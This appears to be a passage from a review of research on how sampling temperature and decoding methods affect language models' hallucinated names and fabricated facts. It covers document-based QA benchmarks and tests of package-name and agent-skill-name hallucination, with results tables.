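Yeom and colleagues say that cases with a probability of at least 0.2 show that the right answer was available to the model. That is doubtful when the right and wrong answers share a first token. The researchers acknowledge that a high probability for "Adam" may reflect a strong preference for Adam Levine rather than any support for Adam Smith. If so, a higher temperature would be unlikely to recover the right surname. In the largest models, once the first two tokens matched the right answer, the continuation was often almost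 certain, even when it led to the wrong person.

Splitting a name into tokens can also make greedy decoding worse than sampling. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Tokens that could begin one of its accepted names had a combined probability of 50%, split mainly among "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). "Mos", as in Moscow, had 31%, so greedy decoding chose it. At T=1, the model would start with an acceptable token about half the time, though it could still go wrong later.

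This example shows how a temperature above 0 can help without adding knowledge. The benefit is probably limited, because only 3% to 10% of all errors were answers in which greedy decoding chose an unacceptable first token although the acceptable ones had a combined probability of at least 0.2. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the usual cause was one very probable wrong token rather than a split between spellings. Yeom and colleagues left the effect of temperature to future work.

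### How one wrong token leads to others

A wrong name can affect everything after it, because a model continues from its own earlier tokens. Later sentences may add a career, a birthplace and publications to match the name. Those sentences can be false even if the model would have got the same facts right when asked separately.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, flight connections and US senators. When asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. Asked separately about Hale's education, it correctly said he had attended Bowdoin College. Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false supporting claims as false when it saw them in isolation, and GPT-4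 recognized 87%.

Many of the errors stemmed from the initial answer. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning, and then justified that answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a higher temperature would prevent this.

| Model and questions | Wrong at T=0 | Wrong at T=0.6 | Wrong at T=0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all three sets | 60.1% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
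| GPT-4, all three sets | 83.4% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| ChatGPT, senators only | 30.6% | 31.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4, senators only | 87.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The senator questions are the most relevant because a wrong "yes" normally came with a person's name. ChatGPT's error rate rose by two percentage points between T=0 and T=0.9, while GPT-4's fell by slightly more than two. Differences this small over 500 questions could be due to chance. Asking these two early models to think step by step had a far larger effect than changing the temperature, removing every error on the senator questions.

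Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in longer answers. He had open-weight models write about a wide range of topics and used Claude with web search to check each factual claim. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the previous one was, by a factor that rose from 1.08 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with 8 billion. Difficult topics could produce some of this clustering, since a model that lacks one fact about an obscure person may lack others. To reduce that problem, he also compared claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones, and the pattern remained.

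Temperature has limited influence after the first mistake, possibly because the model's next-token distribution flattened only briefly. It became much flatter at the start of an unsupported claim, where temperature could make a large difference, but more than half of the extra uncertainty was gone within one token. The model's disagreement with a larger reference model took three to five tokens to fall by half. For a few tokens, then, the text was still continuing the unsupported claim while the model's own probabilities looked fairly normal, and changing the temperature then would have less effect.

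Chakrabarti then changed the sampling by suppressing tokens on which the model and the reference model disagreed unusually strongly, at points where their choices diverged sharply. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The result supports the view that errors during sampling cause later ones, but it does not show that lowering the temperature would also reduce them, because the method relies on a stronger model. When he repeated the original measurement with greedy decoding and at T=0.5, an unsupported claim still made the next one more likely. A low temperature may therefore prevent some first mistakes, but a mistake made under greedy decoding can still lead to others.

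### Named-entity errors under greedy and top-p decoding

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), an influential early study of sampling and invented names, varied top-p instead of temperature. Lee, Ping and colleagues gave base models a sentence to continue, then calculated the share of named entities in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Partial matches counted as correct, so "Obama" would match "Barack Hussein Obama II". The table gives results for prompts that were true statements.

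| Model size (parameters) | Greedy decoding | Top-p of 0.9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 15.1 points |
| 357 million | 43.0% | 56.7% | 13.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 12.6 points |
| 8.3 billion | 28.1% | 40.6% | 12.5 points |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 12.5 points |

Random sampling raised the error rate by 12 to 15 points at every size. The unsure model described earlier shows why a top-p of 0.9 still allows many errors. At T=1, the filter would keep the right name and thirty of the forty wrong ones, so the chance of a wrong name would fall only from 40% to 33%.

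These figures probably overstate the harm. A true name counts as an error if it is missing from the chosen Wikipedia article, and more varied text is likely to depart further from that article. Greedy decoding also had fewer chances to introduce a new wrong name because it often repeated itself. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, about a third of greedy continuations ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% for top-p. Still, the measure tracked accuracy fairly well. Its correlation with an expert's judgment of whether a passage was factual was −0.77, although it was only −0.46 with a majority vote that included two less experienced annotators.

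With greedy decoding, about one in five names from the largest model was still unsupported. Lee and colleagues found that the model often mixed up similar entities. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who also writes fiction. The model had given the wrong author the highest probability, so removing randomness could not prevent this error.

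Lee and colleagues also proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling. They reasoned that randomness does more damage late in a sentence, when fewer words can make it true. Almost anything can follow "Samuel Witwer's", but after "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran", the model has nearly committed itself to a claim. Their method therefore lowers top-p as each sentence proceeds. For the token in position t, the cut-off is

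pₜ = max(ω, p × λ^(t − 1))

where p is the starting value, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor that preserves some variety. The cut-off returns to p at the start of each sentence. With p=0.9, λ=0.9 and ω=0.3, it falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.59 at the fifth and reaches the floor at the twelfth.

With those settings, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had an entity error rate of 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding and well below the 52.4% of ordinary top-p. But its output was less varied than top-p's, scoring 0.55 on a measure of distinct four-word sequences, compared with 0.88 for top-p and 0.05 for greedy decoding. Repetition was 7.1%, far lower than with greedy decoding but higher than with top-p.

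A token's position in a sentence is only a rough guide to its risk, because a sentence can start with a name or end with a harmless adjective. Chang and colleagues later tried to estimate the risk at each token directly by training a small model to predict how uncertain an infinitely large model would be about the next token. Larger models tend to be more certain of facts, but many ways to begin a sentence remain plausible at any model size. If the model writing the text is much less certain than the infinitely large model is predicted to be, their method lowers top-p. Otherwise, it allows more variety.

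On the same benchmark, with the open-weight base model Pythia 6.9B, the method improved both factual accuracy and variety compared with ordinary top-p sampling. All nine existing sampling methods examined improved one but worsened the other. Combined with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that a large model rates more highly than a small one does, the new method produced text that was more factual than greedy decoding and more varied than sampling with a top-p of 0.5. Greedy decoding therefore does not give the lowest possible rate of factual errors, even when the model's parameters stay the same.

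## What temperature does when the answer lies in supplied documents

When a supplied document contains the answer to a question, the model can copy the right name instead of remembering it. A model that finds the name will usually give it a far higher probability than any other. The arithmetic in the previous section implies little change between T=0 and T=1, because the right name remains much more likely than the others at both settings. Hallucination is a greater risk when the document does not contain the answer, because the model has nothing to copy and must either decline or invent something.

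### A test with known answers

Roig's March 2026 study tested both situations, using about 172 billion tokens of text. In his method, called RIKER, software fills a database with made-up entities, relationships and facts, and fixed templates then turn the records into documents. Because the database holds the correct answer to every question, a program can score the replies without a human or a second model as judge. Models cannot have seen the made-up records in training.

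Some questions require a fact from one document, and others require combining several documents, for example by counting or adding. The rest are probes with no true answer, which are used to measure the fabrication rate. A probe may be about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out.

In the first kind of probe, the question supplies a nonexistent name, and the model's mistake is to invent facts about it. The invented answer may be a person, a date or an amount, so the fabrication rate is not a count of invented names.

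Roig tested 35 open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and ran each configuration eight times. All 35 models were tested with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also with 128,000, and 11 also with 200,000.

### Fabrication rates by model

The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that selected models reached at any temperature and on any hardware.

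| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |
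| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 78.27% | 85.76% | not tested |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the probes at 32,000 tokens. Most models did worse with longer documents. GLM 4.6 went from one of the best models to one that answered most of the unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%.

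A model could be good at finding facts and still often invent them. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.47% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.18%, but their lowest fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes mainly from training.

### Does a higher temperature reduce fabrication?

T=0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of Roig's 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It was one of four settings, so chance alone would give it 22 or 23, and the count leans towards T=0. Roig's headline result is that a non-zero setting did best in the other 48, but that is 53% of combinations, well below the 75% expected by chance. T=0 was also best more than a quarter of the time on every other measure.

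| Measure | Combinations in which T=0 was best |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Combining several documents | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| Accuracy on single-document questions and probes together | 49 of 90 (54%) |
| Accuracy on single-document questions | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| Fabrication | 42 of 90 (47%) |

T=0 uses greedy decoding, unlike the other three settings, so it could give the best result about half the time without being better on average. It did best on fabrication 47% of the time, which fits this explanation. It did best on overall accuracy 60% of the time, which is some evidence that T=0 helps models find and combine facts.

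Even that evidence is weak, because the 90 combinations are not independent. They cover at most 72 pairs of model and document length, so at least 18 repeat a pair on different hardware. A model that does well at T=0 with short documents may well also do well with long ones. If the true share were 50%, 90 independent trials would usually give a result between 40% and 60%, while 35 independent trials, one per model, would usually give one between 33% and 67%.

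The size of the differences is more informative than the number of wins. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about two percentage points. This gap compares the best and worst settings, whichever they are, although Roig later describes it as the advantage of T=0. A few models were more sensitive, including Llama 3.2 3B, with a gap of 8.77 points, and Llama 3.1 405B, with a gap of 7.89. At 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below two points.

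Roig's tables allow a similar estimate for fabrication, because they list each model's rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and its lowest rate at any setting. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference between the two is 0.2 points. For 14 of the 35 models there is no difference, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures overstate the effect of temperature, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to fall below the true rate and because some of the difference comes from hardware. A user who had already chosen the temperature for accuracy would have gained very little by changing it to limit fabrication.

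The direction of the effect also seems to vary between models. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose with temperature, from 6.35% to 8.43% at 32,000 tokens on Nvidia hardware, and from 7.71% at T=0 to 9.79% at T=1 at 128,000 tokens on AMD hardware. The older DeepSeek V3's rate apparently fell, from about 29% at T=0 on both kinds of hardware to 26.49% at its best setting.

Software may matter more than either change. On the AMD servers, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time at 32,000 tokens and T=0, more than twice its rate on the Nvidia servers. Roig suspects the cause was an older version of vLLM, the program that ran the models.

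There are other reasons for caution. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI. The study tested no closed models, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. All the documents were in English and came from templates, which probably makes them more uniform than real contracts or reports. Generative AI built the paper's tables from the raw data, and humans reviewed them. Two of the tables give different fabrication rates for GLM 4.5 at what should be the same setting, 1.88% and 1.29%, a gap larger than the median effect just described.

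### Endless repetition at T=0

Temperature had a much clearer effect on replies that never ended. Roig counted every reply that reached the output limit as a loop, in which the model repeats itself or keeps generating text indefinitely. The table shows six of the ten cases with the most notable effects.

| Model and document length | T=0 | T=0.4 | T=0.7 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
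| Qwen3 4B (2507), 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny, 128,000 tokens | 5.07% | 4.02% | 2.21% | 0.33% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of the ten cases, the looping rate fell with each increase in temperature. Roig stresses that GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at T=0 as at T=1, but the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. The 12-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B matters more in practice, since one query in seven produced no usable answer at T=0. Loops were rare at 32,000 tokens, so this is mainly a problem with long documents.

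The likely cause is that a repeated phrase makes its own next repetition more probable. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it cannot leave the loop once that token is the repeated one, while sampling has a small chance of leaving at every token. Suppose a model in a loop gives 99% probability to the next repeated token and 1% to a single token that breaks the pattern. The chance that it is still looping after 500 tokens is 100% at T=0, 99.5% at T=0.4, 49% at T=0.7 and 0.7% at T=1. This would explain why a temperature of 0.4 removed fewer than half of the loops in every row of the table.

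Loops also complicate the comparison of fabrication rates. Roig defines fabrication as the error rate on the probes. If an endless reply counts as an error, loops raise the fabrication rate at T=0 even when the model has invented nothing. For Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens, the effect could shift the comparison by several points.

Roig proposes testing a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used, as another way to prevent loops. In document work, the penalty might make answers worse, because a correct answer often has to repeat the same name several times.

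### Accuracy with real and invented names

A smaller experiment, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), reports the average at each temperature, which avoids the problem of counting wins. The researchers took 100 excerpts from Wikipedia articles on well-known topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten versions of every excerpt, replacing the people, places, organizations, dates and numbers with invented ones while keeping the logic of the text. A model can answer some questions about the Apollo programme from memory, but it has to read the document to answer the same questions about a fictitious space programme.

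Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their study. For two models, they repeated the test at T=0.5 and T=1, averaging three runs at each temperature.

| Model and documents | T=0 | T=0.5 | T=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, real names | 69.67% | 69.42% | 68.81% |
| OLMo-3 7B, invented names | 66.48% | 66.02% | 65.33% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, real names | 91.67% | 91.61% | 91.00% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, invented names | 88.78% | 88.69% | 88.06% |

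Accuracy fell at every temperature step in all four rows, by 0.7 to 1.2 points in total, with most of each drop between T=0.5 and T=1. Each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. However, much of that uncertainty comes from differences between documents, and the same documents were used at every temperature, so the consistent decline suggests a small but real loss. Replacing the names lowered both models' accuracy by about three points, more than raising the temperature from 0 to 1 did.

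Tighidet and colleagues found that the gap between real and invented names changed by at most 0.29 points with temperature, and none of the changes were statistically significant. These models were therefore about as sensitive to temperature when they had to rely on the document as when their memory could help.

The temperature results measure overall accuracy and do not separate fabrications from other errors. For a third of the questions, the correct response is to say that the document lacks the information, and a specific answer would be a fabrication. The other two thirds have answers, which a model can get wrong by misreading a date or making an arithmetic mistake.

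The main experiment used greedy decoding on nine models. When a model failed a reasoning question about a rewritten document, it gave the answer from the original article in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Few of the errors in this test therefore came from a model using a remembered fact, such as the real insurer of a shipment, instead of the one in the document.

### Descriptions and summaries below T=1

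Temperature can have a larger effect in this range. *Can Hallucinations Help?*, a 2025 study of drug discovery, had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The descriptions became less factually consistent as the temperature rose. The study then gave them to a model as extra information for predicting the molecules' properties. Prediction accuracy varied by less than three points and did not fall steadily. The added errors therefore did little harm to the predictions, but they would matter to a chemist who read the descriptions as facts.

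Changing the temperature has not been enough to make models' summaries as faithful as people's. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, a 2026 comparison of human summaries with those of five models, repeated its test at T=0, 0.3 and 0.7, and with a shorter prompt. The human summaries won between 68% and 74% of the faithfulness comparisons in every condition. The detailed prompt gave 68% and the minimal one 74%, so changing the temperature can't have had a larger effect than changing the prompt.

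### Names added to résumés

Document rewriting bears more directly on hallucinated entities, because a rewritten text should contain no names that the original lacks. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to tailor 25 made-up résumés to job advertisements. Some advertisements mentioned cloud computing services that the candidate had never used, and others mentioned technology newer than the candidate's jobs, which could lead the model to add false details.

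The most common error was to add a rival provider's services. In one case, the original résumé described work with Amazon's AWS Glue and Athena, and the new version credited the candidate with Microsoft's Azure Data Factory and Synapse Analytics. The Microsoft products exist, but in a grounded task they are hallucinated entities because the source does not mention them. Other errors put a technology into a job that ended before the technology was released.

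| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Standard deviation | Errors per résumé, full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 2.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 2.91 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.63 | 0.24 |

Without safeguards, total errors fell from 62 at T=0 to 45 at T=1. Foreign cloud services accounted for the whole decrease, falling from 55 to 36, while other errors rose from 7 to 9. The fall in the total is contrary to the common claim, but the results vary too much to establish a benefit from higher temperature. The standard deviation exceeds the mean at every temperature, which suggests that a few résumés contributed most of the errors. The 95% interval at T=0, about 1 to 4 errors per résumé, easily includes the average at T=1. Indukuri and Agrawal are also cautious about the trend.

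One possible explanation is that the advertisement makes the foreign product the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding would then insert it every time, while sampling would sometimes choose a word from the original résumé. The experiment did not record the token probabilities needed to check this.

The trend reverses with the safeguards on, which include prompt rules against adding facts, release dates for technologies, automatic checks, and a second model that reviews the result. Across all 25 résumés, errors rose from three at T=0 to six at T=1, and technologies from the wrong period rose from one to four. At T=1 but not at T=0, for example, the model gave a bank analyst experience with vector databases for semantic search in a job that ended in 2019. Indukuri and Agrawal conclude that models follow instructions less reliably at higher temperatures. That is plausible, but a difference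 of three errors could easily be chance.

The count with safeguards is also incomplete. One safeguard uses the same code as the scoring program to find foreign cloud services, so it had already removed anything the program could have counted. The comparison between prompts at T=0 does not have this flaw because it tested the prompt rules without the other safeguards. The rules reduced the number of detected errors from 62 to zero.

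### False details in the prompt

Sometimes the supplied text contains the invented entity. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 clinical cases, each with one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases, and six models responded to them under three conditions: default settings, T=0, and a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail.

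The six models had an average hallucination rate of 66% with default settings, and setting the temperature to 0 did not significantly improve it. A cautionary prompt reduced the average to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six, the prompt reduced the rate from 53% to 23%.

This result makes sense because the model treats a test named in a patient's notes as strong evidence that the test exists, so the most probable continuation is to interpret it. Greedy decoding selects that continuation. Changing the temperature does not alter which continuation is most probable, though a warning in the prompt can.

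These errors also show a limit of checking answers against their source. The fabricated test is in the supplied text, so an answer that repeats it would pass a string match. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for hospital software, combines a temperature of 0.2 with a filter that rejects any number that does not come from the prompt. The filter can block a reading the model invents, but it would let through a false one already in the patient's data.

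### Above T=1

Most recent tests of document-based tasks stop at T=1, but an older result suggests that errors can rise steeply above some temperature. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gave models a passage of background knowledge and a conversation to continue, then measured how often the replies contained hallucinations. The rate was low and fairly stable at lower temperatures, then rose suddenly. The share of conversations with at least one hallucination followed the same pattern.

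At T=1, GPT-4o hallucinated in 2.77% of its replies but in 11.70% of its conversations, which averaged four or five replies. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 10.87% and 36.96%. A modest increase in the rate per reply can therefore become a large increase over a conversation in which a user asks several questions about the same document.

The arithmetic of sampling can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose that a model copying from a document gives the right token a probability of 99.99% at each step, and that 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01% equally. For an answer of 200 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one unsuitable token is as follows:

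| Temperature | Chance of at least one unsuitable token |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | less than 0.001% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.2 | 35% |
| 1.5 | more than 99.9% |

Real distributions are less even than in the example, and one stray token doesn't always produce a false name. It may only spoil a word, or the model may recover. But the example shows why a model can look insensitive to temperature up to T=1 and then fail abruptly. It also shows how much the other sampler settings matter. At T=1.5, the right token still has a probability of about 96%, so a top-p of 0.9 would prevent the error by removing every unsuitable token.

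In Luo and colleagues' results, the direction of the rise is more certain than its steepness. They labelled the replies with HalluJudge, a model they had trained for the purpose. It was 86% accurate on test data, but the model-written examples in its training data were sampled at T=1. Text sampled at much higher temperatures may have looked unlike its training data, and it could have marked garbled replies as hallucinations even when they asserted nothing false. The models tested are also several generations old.

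*From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 study of hallucination detection, sampled several answers to each question at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and grouped them by meaning. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions for which all the answers meant the same thing. They did not consistently make hallucinations easier to detect, because some of the added variety was unrelated to errors. The study confirms that temperature changes the meaning of answers as well as their wording, but it does not report how many of the new meanings were false.

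When the answer lies in supplied documents, the evidence suggests that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changes most models' accuracy by a few points at most and may raise or lower fabrication. The choice of model, the length of the documents and the wording of the prompt all matter more. A user with very long documents has a good reason to avoid T=0, since the model can get stuck repeating itself, which can spoil more answers than a slightly higher temperature would. Above 1, errors are likely to rise sharply unless the sampler removes improbable tokens, but recent measurements are too scarce to show where the rise begins for current models.

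## What temperature does when a name must exist in the world

A model that recommends a software package usually has no document to copy from, so it has to recall a registered name exactly or the package will not install. These tasks are easy to score because a public registry shows whether each name exists. False names also create a security risk, since someone could publish harmful software under them.

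### Python packages from T=0 to T=5

In *We Have a Package for You!*, an early large study of package names, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and list the packages each task required. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the official registries. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and 21.7% for open-weight models.

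The temperature tests covered only Python and a few of these models. Every model gave more false names as the temperature rose, but for OpenAI's models the increase was slight from T=0 to T=1 and steep from T=1 to T=2. At T=2, the rate of false names was 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open-weight models were tested up to T=5, and at the highest settings they produced more false names than real ones.

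Spracklen and colleagues tried filtering out improbable tokens, with top-p values down to 0.4, top-k values down to 5 and min-p values up to 0.3, but the false-name rate rose by an average of 1.16%. These filters should have lowered the rate if most false names came from sampling improbable tokens.

A repetition test gives a likely reason. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. For 43% of the prompts, the same false name came back in all ten runs, and for 39% it never came back. A lower temperature could plausibly prevent the errors that never recurred, but not those that recurred every time. However, in the main experiment the models listed packages at T=0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. If the repetition test used the same setting, it overstates how often a name would recur at an ordinary temperature.

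### Greedy decoding against T=1 in small models

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, compared greedy decoding with T=1. Eight open-weight models recommended packages for 1,000 tasks in each of four programming languages. Averaged across models and languages, the share of false names was 29.7% at T=1 and 25.6% with greedy decoding.

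| Model | T=1 | Greedy decoding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 23.3% | −23.6 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37.9% | 23.5% | −14.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 18.8% | −7.6 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.4% | 16.8% | −1.6 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 23.0% | 23.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.6% | 30.6% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 17.6% | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 38.9% | 51.7% | +12.8 points |

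The average combines large effects in opposite directions. Qwen 1.5B accounts for nearly three-quarters of the improvement, and without it the average would fall by only 1.3 points. The smallest DeepSeek model did much worse with greedy decoding in all four languages.

DeepSeek 6.7B and Llama 8B have exactly the same rate at both settings in every language, even though their results varied between runs at T=1. An error in the published table seems more likely than a true match. Without these two models, the average falls from 30.7% to 25.3%.

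Some of the improvement may also come from shorter lists. For Python, the eight models gave 79,965 names at T=1 and 47,796 with greedy decoding. Prompts that drew long lists tended to have a higher share of false names, perhaps because the models ran out of real packages they could name. On Rust tasks at T=1, 63.1% of the names from Qwen 1.5B were false, but the average share per prompt was 39.8%, because a minority of prompts drew long lists that contained many of the errors.

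A shorter list also contains fewer real packages. In Python, the number fell from about 60,200 to about 38,600. Greedy decoding still scored highest on the study's measure of usefulness, which rewards lists that match the task and penalizes irrelevant or missing packages.

Greedy decoding gave no such benefit when the prompt itself asked for a nonexistent package. For Python, the average rate was 73% at T=1 and 77% with greedy decoding. As with the fabricated medical tests in the previous section, models built on a false name in the prompt.

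Djire and colleagues also corrected a counting error that affects earlier work. Modules such as os and math are part of Python itself, so the package registry does not list them, and a simple lookup counts them as hallucinated. Without the correction, their Python hallucination rate would have been 7.6 points higher at T=1 and 8.1 points higher with greedy decoding. The error therefore inflates the rates but barely affects the comparison between temperatures. Spracklen and colleagues checked names only against the registries, so their Python rates may be too high.

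### Why Rust appears insensitive to temperature

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a different pattern for Rust, whose packages are called crates. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks. A program extracted 48,494 crate names from the code, and 10,779 of them (22.23%) were not on the researchers' list of real crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%.

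The researchers then ran four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Rates stayed between 16.2% and 26.1%, with no consistent trend. If temperature had no effect, differences at least this large would arise about half the time (p = 0.49). The test had only 20 data points, one for each combination of model and temperature, so it could have missed a small effect. It should have detected a steep rise like the one Spracklen and colleagues found above a temperature of 1.

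The two studies largely agree up to T=1. There are several possible explanations for why Rust code did not get worse at higher temperatures.

Many of the errors are systematic. Zheng and colleagues classify 45.47% of the false names as modules (sections within a crate) that the model treated as separate crates. The most common was "thread", which is part of Rust's standard library. A model that has learned the wrong convention may give the wrong form a high probability, and the earlier arithmetic shows why such errors change little with temperature.

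Some of these names may not be model errors. The extraction program searched for names in front of a double colon. A Rust programmer can import the standard library's thread module and then correctly write "thread::spawn". If the program did not check for the import, it would count "thread" as a false crate. Five of the ten most common false names were "trefcell", "tu32", "ttcplistener", "thashset" and "tpoll". These are real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, possibly left over from a tab character.

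Extraction mistakes of this kind would occur at every temperature and make the rates look alike. They would also explain two other results. Qwen2.5-Coder had nearly the same rate with 0.5 billion parameters (20.41%) as with 32 billion (20.07%). Supplying real crate names in the prompt changed the rate by less than two points in each of three models, whereas the same approach cut Rust errors by an average of 24.9 points in Djire and colleagues' experiments.

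The sampler may also have limited the effect of temperature. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% from T=0 to T=5. At T=5, a token whose logit is 10 higher than another's is only about seven times as likely to be chosen. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, unrestricted sampling would produce gibberish. But if the software applies a top-p of 0.9 before the temperature, any token with a probability above 90% at T=1 is the only candidate left, and no temperature can change the choice. The main experiment used the models' default configurations, which may have included such a filter.

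The two studies also collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked for a list of packages, so a garbled word would count as a false package. Zheng and colleagues extracted names only from text that followed certain patterns of Rust code, so garbled text that did not fit a pattern would not be counted.

Zheng and colleagues suggest instead that models have seen too little Rust in training for the temperature to matter much. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) found that the rate of package hallucination does depend on the programming language, as well as on the model, its size, and how specific the request is. But the language alone probably does not explain why temperature made little difference. In the experiments of Djire and colleagues, switching from T=1 to greedy decoding on Rust tasks lowered Qwen 1.5B's rate from 63.1% to 31.7% and raised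 DeepSeek 1.3B's from 49.1% to 70.7%.

The models are also from different generations. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) took prompts from real chatbot conversations, mostly with GPT-3.5, and ran them through newer models. The newer models invented fewer packages, and most of the names they did invent appeared only once. The persistent false names that Spracklen and colleagues found may therefore be less common now, at least for Python and JavaScript.

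### Names of agent skills

Yuan and colleagues tested newer models on the names of agent skills, the downloadable instruction files described earlier. These names were unfamiliar because the standard for the files dates from December 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. The researchers sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of them models on their own and eight of them agents, which are models running in software that lets them use tools. A third of the prompts were real questions from developer forums. The rest described popular skills, and the model had to supply each skill's exact name.

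The researchers first looked for each name in an index of skill registries and other public collections. If it was missing, they searched GitHub for a skill file with that name. They counted a name as false only if neither search found it. The table shows some of the results.

| Configuration | Distinct names that were false | Prompts with no name returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 6.5% | 52.5% |
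| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, without web search | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Ministral-3 8B in OpenCode | 62.0% | 81.8% |

Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-mini's low rate of 6.5% mainly to its silence on half of the prompts. That explanation is doubtful because Claude Opus 4.7 was silent slightly more often and had a rate of 36.7%. GPT-5.4-mini also returned 5,207 distinct real names, more than any other configuration. Its rate was about four times as high inside OpenCode or OpenClaw, so the surrounding software can have a large effect.

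Every configuration except Claude Opus 4.7 could search the web, though a search is a poor check on skill names. False names were more common on the forum questions (43.1% on average) than on the descriptions (29.4%). Many forum questions had no suitable skill, so the correct response was to return nothing.

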